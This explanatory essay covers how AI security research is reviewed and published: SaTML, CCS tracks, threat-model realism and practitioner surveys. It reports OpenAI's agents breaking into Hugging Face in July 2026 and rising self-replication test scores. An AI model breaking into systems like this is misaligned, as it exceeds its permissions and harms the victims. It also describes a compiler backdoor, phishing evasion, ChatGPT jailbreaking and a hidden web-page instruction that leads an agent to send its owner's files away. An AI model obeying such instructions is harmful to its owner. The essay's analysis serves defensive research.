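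Giovanni Apruzzese, then a postdoctoral researcher, described a paper of his that top security conferences had rejected four times. It concerned machine learning in 5G mobile networks and assumed a much more limited attacker than usual, one who fully controls their own phone but can't see the network's models or even the models' outputs. The attacker can only observe changes in how the network behaves, such as a different radio signal.

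According to Apruzzese, each time he submitted the paper, reviewers objected that details about the datasets were missing. The details were in the appendix, which apparently none of the reviewers had read. He thought reviewers were harder on datasets they didn't recognise, while they let papers that used familiar benchmarks say very little about them. A journal on network management eventually published his paper.

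This is one author's account of confidential reviews, and he says the reviewers had other objections too. But if he is right, a realistic attacker wasn't enough to satisfy the security reviewers, who preferred familiar benchmarks, as ML reviewers do.

Another group, which included Carlini and researchers from Facebook and NortonLifeLock, looked for a way to measure how much effort a defence adds to an attack. They agreed that the number of queries an attacker needs would be a useful measure in most settings. It could suit both communities, because ML reviewers could compare the numbers and security reviewers could see how much effort an attack would take.

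The best version of this measure depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who needs to get one particular film past a copyright filter faces a typical case, so the average or median number of queries is informative. Someone who wants to post any nude image can pick whichever one is easiest to disguise. If the median image takes 10,000 queries but one in twenty takes only 50, the filter would seriously hinder the first attacker but hardly affect the second.

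The Dagstuhl seminar may have led directly to at least one paper. *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, published at the first SaTML conference, is about the gap between attack research and practice. Five of its six authors had attended the seminar, about seven weeks before the conference's deadline.

### A conference for both communities

SaTML, the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, first met in February 2023. Its program chairs were Patrick McDaniel and Nicolas Papernot, who had complained in their 2018 survey that research on the subject was scattered and lacked a shared vocabulary. Papernot (2022) said in the announcement, *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, that the conference would help develop "a unified, coherent scientific community".

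Papernot chaired the 2024 conference with Carmela Troncoso. Konrad Rieck, one of the Dagstuhl organisers, chaired the 2026 conference in Munich with Rachel Cummings, according to *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions* (2026), a page from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where Rieck leads a group on machine learning and security. SaTML's calls don't include a breakdown of reviewers by field.

SaTML's rules combine features of security and machine learning venues. Like most leading security conferences, SaTML accepts SoK papers, and it allows 12 pages of main text in two columns. It also accepts position papers, as NeurIPS does, and lets authors revise their papers during the discussion, as ICLR does.

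Under IEEE's call for the 2025 conference, each paper first gets two reviews, and the chairs reject it if these leave it no path to acceptance. The remaining papers get more reviews, and their authors have two weeks to revise them and exchange anonymous messages with the reviewers. The committee can also ask for a major revision, which the same reviewers judge. The first decision came 76 days after the submission deadline.

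The marketplace paper should have a better chance here than at most venues. Under IEEE's first call, a research paper must present "new work, evidence, or ideas", so new evidence about an old algorithm could be enough. The paper would also have room for both the theorem and the cost estimate. But the call doesn't guarantee that the first two reviewers will come from different fields. If neither knows anything about online fraud, the paper could be rejected before anyone familiar with the subject has read it.

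Since its first edition, SaTML has also required authors to attach the reviews from a paper's last rejection, unedited except to keep them anonymous, and explain how they responded. This could help a paper that moves between the communities. If NeurIPS reviewers rejected it because the algorithm was old, SaTML reviewers can see that and decide whether it matters. The earlier rejection may also influence them, and nobody has tested which effect is stronger.

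### What SaTML publishes

The table of contents from IEEE (2023) lists 40 papers for the first conference. They fall into these groups of sessions:

| Sessions in 2023 | Papers |
|---|---|
| Integrity of models, during training and afterwards | 12 |
| Fairness, interpretability and responsible AI | 10 |
| Privacy, and distributed or collaborative learning | 9 |
| Verification | 5 |
| Model governance, such as removing data from a trained model | 4 |

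So about a quarter of the papers were in sessions whose main subject wasn't security. The session on the integrity of finished models had nine papers, including some that weren't about attacks or defences. Eykholt and colleagues counted 25 papers on evasion attacks and defences accepted by IEEE S&P and USENIX Security combined in the same year. SaTML was a useful addition but far too small to replace the general venues.

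Staff at Arthur, an AI company that had a paper at the conference, wrote about the event in *Reflections on SaTML 2023* (2023). They thought the many practitioners made it feel practical and that large technology companies did not dominate it. The table of contents is consistent with this, since eight of the 40 papers have an author from Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta or Microsoft.

The second conference published 34 papers, as Wyllie (2024) reports in *Secure and Trustworthy ML 2024*. One of them, ImpNet, shows why a combined venue might be useful. It plants a backdoor in the compiler, the program that translates a model's code into machine instructions, so someone who checked only the training data would never find it. A reviewer needs to know about compilers to judge whether an attacker could do this, and about machine learning to judge what the backdoor does to the model.

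SaTML also publishes work on how to run experiments properly. In 2026, Arp and several colleagues presented a paper on collecting data to test Android malware detectors. They identified five new factors that affect how reliable the tests are.

SaTML's calls for papers don't give submission totals. Without them, nobody can calculate its acceptance rate or tell whether the fall from 40 papers to 34 reflects less interest or stricter reviewing.

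### First choice or second?

There are no public data on whether authors send SaTML their best work or papers that other conferences have rejected, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

The rankings give authors a reason to submit to other venues before SaTML. CSRankings didn't list SaTML among its security conferences in July 2026, and the China Computer Federation's 2022 list came out before the first SaTML was held. An author who needs a class A paper for a degree or a promotion would do better to start with one of the seven leading venues.

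SaTML's deadline is also convenient for authors whose papers were recently rejected. It was September 27 in 2024, and IEEE announced a deadline of September 24, 2025 for the following conference. In 2026, NeurIPS's decisions and ICLR's deadline also fell in late September. If the dates were similar in earlier years, an author rejected by NeurIPS could resubmit to SaTML or ICLR within days. But SaTML's timing would suit new work finished over the summer just as well.

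Some authors clearly care about the conference itself. Papernot told Wyllie it was exciting that a community first built up at workshops and other conferences "now has its own home". He is a founder of the conference, and Wyllie was his student, so his view isn't independent.

SaTML's chairs could answer much of the question by counting the submissions that arrived with earlier reviews attached and noting which conferences the reviews came from. That would also give the first real figures on papers moving between the two communities. The count would miss some earlier submissions because authors attach only the latest reviews. A paper rejected by NeurIPS and then by CCS would arrive with only the CCS reviews.

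### A separate committee at CCS

ACM CCS has kept AI security within a general conference but given it its own committee. ACM CCS's *Program Committee* lists ten tracks for 2025. "Machine Learning and Security" had three chairs, more than any other track, and 105 reviewers, compared with 19 reviewers for formal methods.

This makes it much easier to find a specialist. Of the 21 security reviewers Soneji and colleagues interviewed in 2019 and 2020, only two listed machine learning or AI security among their interests. If a large committee had the same mix and its chairs picked three reviewers at random, the probability that a paper would get no specialist is

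(19/21)³ ≈ 0.74.

Chairs don't pick reviewers at random, so the actual risk was lower. But the few specialists on such a committee would soon have had more papers than they could review.

The 2025 track committee included several people who had publicly criticised research in the field. Kevin Eykholt had argued that reviewers were too hard on defences, Milad Nasr had broken twelve defences, and Daniel Olszewski had tried to run the code from hundreds of papers. About a fifth of the reviewers worked for companies, which should help the committee judge whether an attack is practical.

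For 2026, CCS renamed the track "Security and Privacy of Machine Learning". The old name could have covered a paper on a malware detector as well as one on attacking it. The new name matches the rule that sends papers using ML for security to other tracks.

A separate committee might also isolate the subject. Specialists can become used to assumptions that an outsider would question, as ML researchers did with invisible changes to images. Papers can also fail to fit a single track. An attack on a phishing detector needs a reviewer who understands the web, and a paper on membership inference could go to either the machine-learning track or the privacy track. CCS reduces this problem by letting papers go to reviewers from other tracks.

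CCS hasn't published a comparison of its decisions with and without a separate committee. The closest evidence is the encouraging result from a computational linguistics conference, but that conference matched reviewers to papers by type of contribution, while CCS divides papers into tracks by subject.

Researchers still submit AI security papers to general conferences. AI security was the largest category of submissions at NDSS in 2025, two years after the first SaTML, and the NDSS Symposium commentary calls this a "rapid and necessary pivot" towards the risks of generative AI.

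### A journal

ACM has also created a journal for AI security and privacy. Journals can help authors whose work takes a long time, because they usually accept submissions all year and send a revised paper back to the same reviewers. The marketplace team could spend six months testing the real filter without missing a deadline or having to satisfy new reviewers. A journal published Apruzzese's 5G paper after four conferences had rejected it.

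A journal paper may earn its authors less credit, however. CSRankings counts only conference papers, and many researchers in both fields mainly read conference proceedings. NeurIPS's track for journal papers can help them reach these researchers, but it covers only three journals. There is no evidence yet on whether ACM's journal attracts papers that failed at conferences, or whether its reviewers are better at judging work that crosses fields.

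### Artifacts and public meta-reviews

Some reforms that apply to papers on every subject could help AI security in particular. When a conference requires authors to share their code and data, a security reviewer who can't assess an algorithm from its description can at least run it.

Few reviewers have time to run a paper's code, and much of the code that Olszewski and colleagues tried didn't run. Running the code also can't show whether the assumed attacker is realistic. If a paper assumes that a doctor attacking the system has a copy of the hospital's access log, a reviewer could rerun every experiment and still not know whether a doctor could get one.

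Artifacts may be more useful after publication. Because the code for the Sabre defence was public, Carlini could show that the defence failed. Without the code, he would have had to rebuild the defence from the paper, and its developers could have blamed any failure on his version.

It is too early to know what the strictest rules will achieve. USENIX Security's release requirement applies to its 2027 conference, which won't accept any papers until December 2026.

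IEEE S&P's public meta-reviews could also help readers from outside a paper's own field. An ML researcher could learn from a meta-review that the attacker is unrealistic, or a security researcher that the authors tested only one weak attack. This is most useful when a paper is good enough to publish but has a weakness that readers from one field wouldn't notice.

Meta-reviews can only include weaknesses that the reviewers noticed. IEEE S&P introduced them for 2024, the same year it accepted Sabre with its impossible results, so they didn't prevent that mistake. They also don't help anyone study rejected papers.

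### A track for refutations

In 2025, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that ML conferences create a "refutations and critiques" track. They argued that conferences inevitably accept some papers that are wrong or misleading and have no established way to correct them. The new track would give researchers a reputable place to publish corrections.

A critiques track would suit AI security, where much of what researchers know about defences comes from people who broke them. One NeurIPS reviewer faulted Tramèr and colleagues' paper for using familiar techniques. On a critiques track, reviewers would ask whether a submission had disproved the published claims, and doing so with an old technique would be an advantage.

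There are good arguments against a separate track. NeurIPS accepted that paper in its main track, and a critique published elsewhere might carry less weight than the paper it refutes. Researchers could also build careers on easy targets or use the track to attack rivals. Choosing reviewers would be awkward, since the people who know a defence best are often its authors and their competitors. The original authors would need a chance to reply, and they may respond by changing the code, as happened during Carlini's long correspondence about Sabre.

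A critique track at ML conferences would also need to cover papers from other venues to be of much use in AI security. Sabre, for example, appeared at a security conference, where the proposal wouldn't apply.

NeurIPS already has a "negative results" submission type, and SaTML's SoK category is open to papers that challenge long-held beliefs with convincing evidence. But neither is designed for a short paper showing that one published result is wrong.

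A critiques track might attract more submissions than its reviewers could handle. Volunteers who checked ICML papers with AI agents reported false or contested claims in hundreds of them. Separate teams often disagreed, so a conference that invited such critiques would need people to check them.

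## What has this done to research on AI security?

AI security papers at the leading conferences have mostly studied attackers and systems that companies rarely deal with. The main attacks are possible in industry, but attackers there usually see less data and get fewer attempts than researchers assume. Reviewers may have encouraged this mismatch, though much of the evidence for it comes from security venues, where practical relevance should count most.

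### Attackers who don't need gradients

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) compared the research with three cases from industry. Four of its six authors worked for companies, which gave them access that academics seldom have.

The first case is Facebook's system for stopping spam, which has four layers. The first layer looks for scripts and bots, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour typical of spammers, such as acting unusually fast. Only the fourth examines the content, using the kind of model that researchers usually attack. Researchers often imagine a single classifier that looks at a post and either allows or blocks it.

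A spammer who gets blocked can't tell which layer was responsible. Facebook may ban the account, remove the post, ask the user to prove they are human, or wait before acting, and it may respond differently to the same post another time. An attack that learns from thousands of quick answers would probably fail at the first layer. The case study describes a complicated system but doesn't give figures for how much spam gets through, so readers can't judge from it how secure the system is.

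For the second case, they looked for adversarial examples among real phishing pages. A security company's detector had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain in July 2022 and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The phishers' techniques required no knowledge of gradients. They had restyled the company's name on 25 of the 100 pages, blurred its logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. Sixteen pages didn't show the company's name at all.

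Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they can't prove how a phisher made a page. Their sample also left out any page that the detector had confidently passed as harmless, so it would have missed the most successful attacks. The case shows that crude tricks are common and sometimes work, but it doesn't rule out sophisticated ones.

The third case is a 2021 competition in which contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got every page past every detector, and the organisers ranked them by how many queries they had made.

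| Place | Queries | Time and people |
|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | 42 days, two people |
| Third | 608 | 12 days, one person |
| Fourth | 9,982 | Mostly automated, so probably little human effort |

The winners' attack used the fewest queries but may have taken the most working time of the three, although they deliberately waited to see how their rivals did, so 42 days overstates their effort. This complicates the Dagstuhl seminar's suggestion that researchers could use queries to measure how much work a defence adds. A phisher with a deadline might prefer the fourth team's method, provided the detector allowed 10,000 attempts.

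Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar point about resources in an online discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote. He said that calculating an adversarial example takes few resources, but that building a tool to produce varied attacks that share no obvious trait takes many more. He also asked why his company should give priority to this threat when so many attacks of more common kinds already got past its defences.

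### What 88 papers studied

Apruzzese and colleagues then reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that the four security venues published from 2019 to 2021.

| Feature of the paper | Share of the 88 |
|---|---|
| Considers only deep learning | 89% |
| Uses standard benchmarks | 80% |
| Tests on images | 63% |
| Tests on malware, phishing or network intrusion | 5% |
| Experiments on a real machine-learning system | 20% |
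| Doesn't mention costs or economics | 27% |
| Releases its code | 51% |

These papers had all satisfied security reviewers, so the preferences of ML reviewers can't be the whole explanation for unrealistic research. Some may have been submitted to ML venues first and kept image experiments from an earlier version, but the count doesn't show how often that happened. The count also ends in 2021, so it can't show whether the demand for practicality in the 2026 ACM CCS call has made a difference.

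Apruzzese and colleagues blame restricted access for much of the problem. A researcher may be fairly sure that a social network uses machine learning to stop spam, but can't build a realistic copy of the system without knowing how its parts fit together. Even a successful attack on a public service can be hard to interpret. One team found that certain changes to characters made Google Translate mistranslate text, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the fault was in the model or in the software that prepares the text.

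Access doesn't explain everything in the table. Researchers can download collections of malicious apps, yet only 5% of the papers tested on malware, phishing or intrusion. Convenience explains that figure better. Image datasets are free and familiar, and a computer can score small changes to an image automatically, while an altered app has to keep working. Reviewers may also make familiar image datasets more attractive if they ask more questions about a dataset they don't recognise, as Apruzzese found with his paper on 5G networks.

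The papers didn't describe attackers consistently either. A "white-box" attacker knew the training data in some papers but not in others. One paper's "gray-box" attacker had about the same knowledge as another's white-box attacker. A third paper described its attacker, in a single sentence, as having no access to the model and as having access through its API, the interface that lets other software query it. Apruzzese and colleagues advised authors to stop using the "box" terms and to state, for each part of the system, whether the attacker has perfect, limited or no knowledge of it.

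They did not consider any of the 88 papers wrong. Testing an attack on one image model is legitimate, and a reviewer has no strong reason to reject a paper that does so. The gap appears only when someone counts the papers together, and conference reviewers judge them one at a time.

### What 271 practitioners reported

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 271 AI practitioners to find out what attackers could do to ordinary companies. The survey ran from April to July 2023, and about half of the respondents had models in production. The questions were mainly about whether outsiders could see the training data, submit inputs, read the outputs or obtain the model itself.

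The researchers compared the answers with the six most studied attacks: data poisoning, backdoors, evasion, membership inference, model stealing and attribute inference. Model stealing means copying a model by collecting its outputs, and attribute inference means using a model to work out general characteristics of its training data.

Each of the six was possible against at least some respondents' systems, but the proportions differed widely.

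| Attack | What the outsider needs | Respondents whose systems allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | To submit inputs and see outputs | 37.3% |
| Model stealing | To submit inputs and see outputs | 35.3% |
| Evasion without the model | To submit inputs | 34.6% |
| Attribute inference | The model | 4.8% |
| Backdoor | Access to the training data, and to submit inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion with the model | The model, and to submit inputs | 4.1% |

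The percentages are out of all 271 people, including those who skipped some questions, so the true figures may be higher. "Possible" means that the attacker would have the necessary access, not that anyone has tried the attack or that it would work.

Grosse and colleagues concluded that research often assumed attackers could do more than is realistic. Of the 16 poisoning papers in a literature survey they used, 13 let the attacker alter between 10% and 30% of the training data. Only 6.6% of respondents gave outsiders access to their training data. An attacker might also tamper with public data, but 30% of respondents used none and another 20% got less than a tenth of their data from public sources. Even when half of a company's data comes from the web, an attacker would have to control many of the websites to alter 10% of the total.

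The mismatch is less clear for queries. Of 11 evasion attacks that work without access to the model, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and only about 5% of respondents set a limit in that range. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works against systems with a higher limit or none at all, which 24% of respondents had. Grosse and colleagues are right that attacks that need fewer queries deserve more study, since an attack that needed only a handful would be possible against the systems of about 44% of respondents.

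In one respect, real systems may be more exposed than the research suggests. Nearly half of the respondents fine-tuned someone else's model on their own data. An attacker could plant a backdoor in the original model without access to the company. About a third of the backdoor papers studied this possibility.

Knowledge of security had no detectable association with how much access a company gave outsiders. Companies may restrict access for commercial reasons unrelated to attacks. If so, a new product or business model could change the figures quickly. Training may influence what people worry about. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) found that professionals with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, but found no such link for a background in machine learning. They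 surveyed only 12 people, and work experience in machine learning narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.056), so the difference between the two backgrounds could easily be due to chance.

Grosse and colleagues relied on what people said about their own systems, and an attacker might find a way in that the respondents didn't know about. They recruited mainly in Europe and North America. Because they left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, the results cover companies that build or train models and provide little evidence about the many that only connect a language model to their email and files.

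### A small subject with few recorded attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports that research on attacking and defending machine learning was less than 1% of academic AI research "by some counts". The report followed a July 2022 workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a Stanford programme held for specialists from companies, universities and government. The figure is a rough one from a 2022 study of AI safety, a broader subject that also covers accidents and unintended behaviour, though the study may have missed some work on privacy.

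ETO's *ai safety*, a newer page of statistics from the Emerging Technology Observatory, lists 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with an author in the United States. These made up 21% of the total, so there were about 56,000 worldwide. Annual output from China more than quadrupled. But these counts, too, cover AI safety, and the page doesn't give a total for all AI research, so we can't use it to update the 1% figure.

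Musser and colleagues considered many of the barriers to secure AI "social and cultural in nature, not technical". Researchers and companies got credit for small improvements in a model's performance, and many companies thought about security only later. One participant estimated that adding a model to a product took two lines of code, while adding defences could take hundreds. The workshop therefore recommended that researchers who attack models work more closely with security practitioners, that governments fund AI security and free software for it, and that public bodies not only write standards but also provide ways to test or audit models.

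Funding could plausibly explain the amount of research on AI security. Musser and colleagues argued that companies may underinvest in security, leaving a gap for public money to fill. But they didn't compare well-funded topics with poorly funded ones, so their report can't show that more money would have produced more research, or more realistic research.

Evidence of real attacks was also scarce. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched a collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". The following month, Musser and colleagues knew of only one entry about a machine-learning model, a spam filter, in the main US database of software vulnerabilities.

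There may be no recorded attacks on models because attackers had easier methods that worked. But a company needs people who understand machine learning to notice such an attack, and it may not want to publicise one. Workshop participants thought some organisations might even prefer not to look for weaknesses, because flaws in AI attract so much attention. A practitioner who sees no recorded attacks has a reason to spend money elsewhere, and if nobody looks for attacks, none will be recorded.

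### What language models and agents changed

Language models made realistic experiments much easier. Anyone can type an attack into a chatbot, without access to the model's gradients or an agreement with the company that runs it, and the target is the product that people use. Musser and colleagues noted that soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users were working together on prompts that made it ignore its safeguards. By comparison, even the fastest of the leading conferences with current timetables takes 77 days from deadline to first decision.

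A developer may replace a model while a paper about it is still under review, and a rejection delays publication by months. An attack that works on several unrelated models is more likely to remain effective, so authors have a practical reason to care about generality, which ACM CCS already asks for.

Each new model also gives researchers a new target. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) argues that this makes it easier to publish attacks. A researcher can apply a known method to the latest model and report a new weakness. In the paper's count of cited papers, there are about two attacks for every defence at security venues, but near parity at AI venues.

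AI agents, which can take actions such as browsing, running code or sending email, have made it harder to study a model by itself. An attacker who tricks an agent can make it do anything its owner has allowed it to do, whereas tricking a chatbot produces a bad answer.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) covers 116 papers, 44 of them from January 2025 or later. It normally included preprints only if they had at least 20 citations, but dropped that rule for the newest ones because they hadn't had time to be cited. Of the 44 recent papers, 26 had fewer than 20 citations. Anyone who wants an up-to-date picture of agent security has to read work that few other researchers have tested or built on.

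The leading conferences may have been slower to take up the security of agents. Evertz and colleagues sorted the 72 papers they studied from 2023 and 2024 into six topics, including the security of language models and vulnerability detection, but none for agents. Attacks on agents could have been placed under another topic, so this shows only that there weren't yet enough papers on agents for a separate one.

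Some of the demand for protecting the whole system comes from outside the conferences. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what mattered most. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage came first, followed by sharing information about incidents, then a way to control and audit what agents are permitted to do. The top ten also included mathematical proof that a system can't take certain dangerous actions, and a method for managing agents' risks throughout their use. None of the ten was about making a model resist altered inputs.

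For example, such permissions might let an assistant read any web page but require its owner's approval to email a new address. A hidden instruction on a page might cause the model to try to send the owner's files to a stranger. The email would still wait for approval, because software outside the model enforces the rule. But an owner who gets 50 such requests a day may approve them all without reading them.

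Papers about agent permissions could divide reviewers. Security reviewers may find the idea familiar, because their field has used permissions to limit ordinary programs for decades, while ML reviewers may see nothing about learning in it. This is a guess based on the review criteria, and there are no figures on how such papers fare.

There are two reasons to treat the ranking with some caution. Several members of the team worked for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and another co-founded a company that sells tools for monitoring agents. Both companies could profit from the recommendations. The team members disclosed this, and RAND, a research organisation that employed some of the others, had independent reviewers check whether these interests had influenced the results. The ranking also reflects what prominent people consider important, rather than measuring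 which attacks do the most damage.

### Findings that don't wait for a conference

Government institutes and companies often publish on their own websites. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes both on its site and at conferences. *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) announced ten papers at that conference. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on its site, found among other results that models' success rate on tests of the skills they would need to copy themselves rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The main accounts of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, were also published without conference review, in reports from OpenAI and two research organisations, METR and Redwood.

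Speed is one reason to publish this way. Grosse and colleagues finished collecting answers in July 2023 and presented their paper at USENIX Security in August 2024, 13 months later. Analysis and writing took some of that time, but a company that has just had a break-in can't leave its customers waiting a year. Another reason is access, since the organisation that ran a system has its records and outsiders can study them only if it agrees.

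Readers lose some protection when a company publishes its own report, because the company chooses what to include and who checks it. It may leave out details that would help its competitors or embarrass it. An outside organisation can make the account more credible, but only to the extent that the company lets it see the evidence. Conference review doesn't guarantee sound results either, as the impossible results at IEEE S&P showed.

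Secrecy affects defences differently. Zhang points out that companies have good reasons to protect their models and few reasons to explain how, whereas academics can publish any weakness they find from outside. Academics are also better placed to demonstrate an attack than to maintain a defence in a working product for years. Published research could therefore contain few defences even if companies were using many. One survey that Zhang cites reported that its authors were "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several ways of stealing a model. Outsiders cannot tell whether companies have no such defences or are keeping them secret.

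### In defence of unrealistic attackers

Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to keep studying powerful attackers. They consider it appropriate for research to assume an attacker with perfect knowledge, and reasonable for a company to deal with more common threats first.

The assumption that an attacker knows everything about the system is most useful for testing defences. A defence that holds against such an attacker also holds against one who has the same abilities but knows less, which makes a defence paper more convincing. But an attack that succeeds with perfect knowledge might fail completely when a real attacker has only partial knowledge, so the assumption makes an attack paper less convincing, at least if the paper claims that people are in danger.

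It is also sometimes realistic to assume that an attacker has perfect knowledge. Anyone can inspect a language model released for download, or driving software whose code is public. Apruzzese and colleagues cite work by Song and Mittal, which found that inside knowledge gave attackers much less of an advantage than earlier estimates suggested.

Another argument is that research can provide early warning. Software companies can often fix an ordinary flaw with a small update. Musser and colleagues explain that a flaw in a model may require expensive retraining, which can worsen the model's performance, and that some flaws can't be fixed. A company that learns of such a flaw several years before criminals do can design its product differently. Participants in their workshop expected attacks on AI to become more common, and wanted organisations to prepare before that happened.

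But false warnings use up attention. In 2020, the consulting firm Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. Incident collections are incomplete, but the handful of cases that Apruzzese and colleagues found in August 2022 does not suggest attacks on that scale. Practitioners who had heard such predictions for years had some excuse for ignoring later ones.

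Zhang discusses the view that a field should concentrate on attacks until it understands the main threats. This view is more persuasive for agents than for image classifiers, which researchers have been attacking with small changes to images since 2013. Much of the image research is easier to defend as basic science than as security research, as Gilmer and colleagues recognised.

Authors could make an early warning more useful by estimating what the attack would cost the attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues want every threat model to compare costs with likely gains for both the attacker and the defender. Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of happening in a given year and would cost a company $1 million. A defence that stops half of such attacks saves an average of $10,000 a year, so it isn't worth buying for $50,000 a year. If the attack becomes cheap enough that its probability rises to 20%,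 the same defence saves $100,000 a year and is worth buying at that price.

These estimates would often be crude, especially for the attacker's time and expertise, but they would give practitioners something to check later. A paper might say that an attack needs $200,000 of computing and a copy of the model, and that nobody would currently spend that much to get past a spam filter. If computing becomes much cheaper, or the developer releases the model, readers can work out that the attack has become realistic without waiting for another paper.
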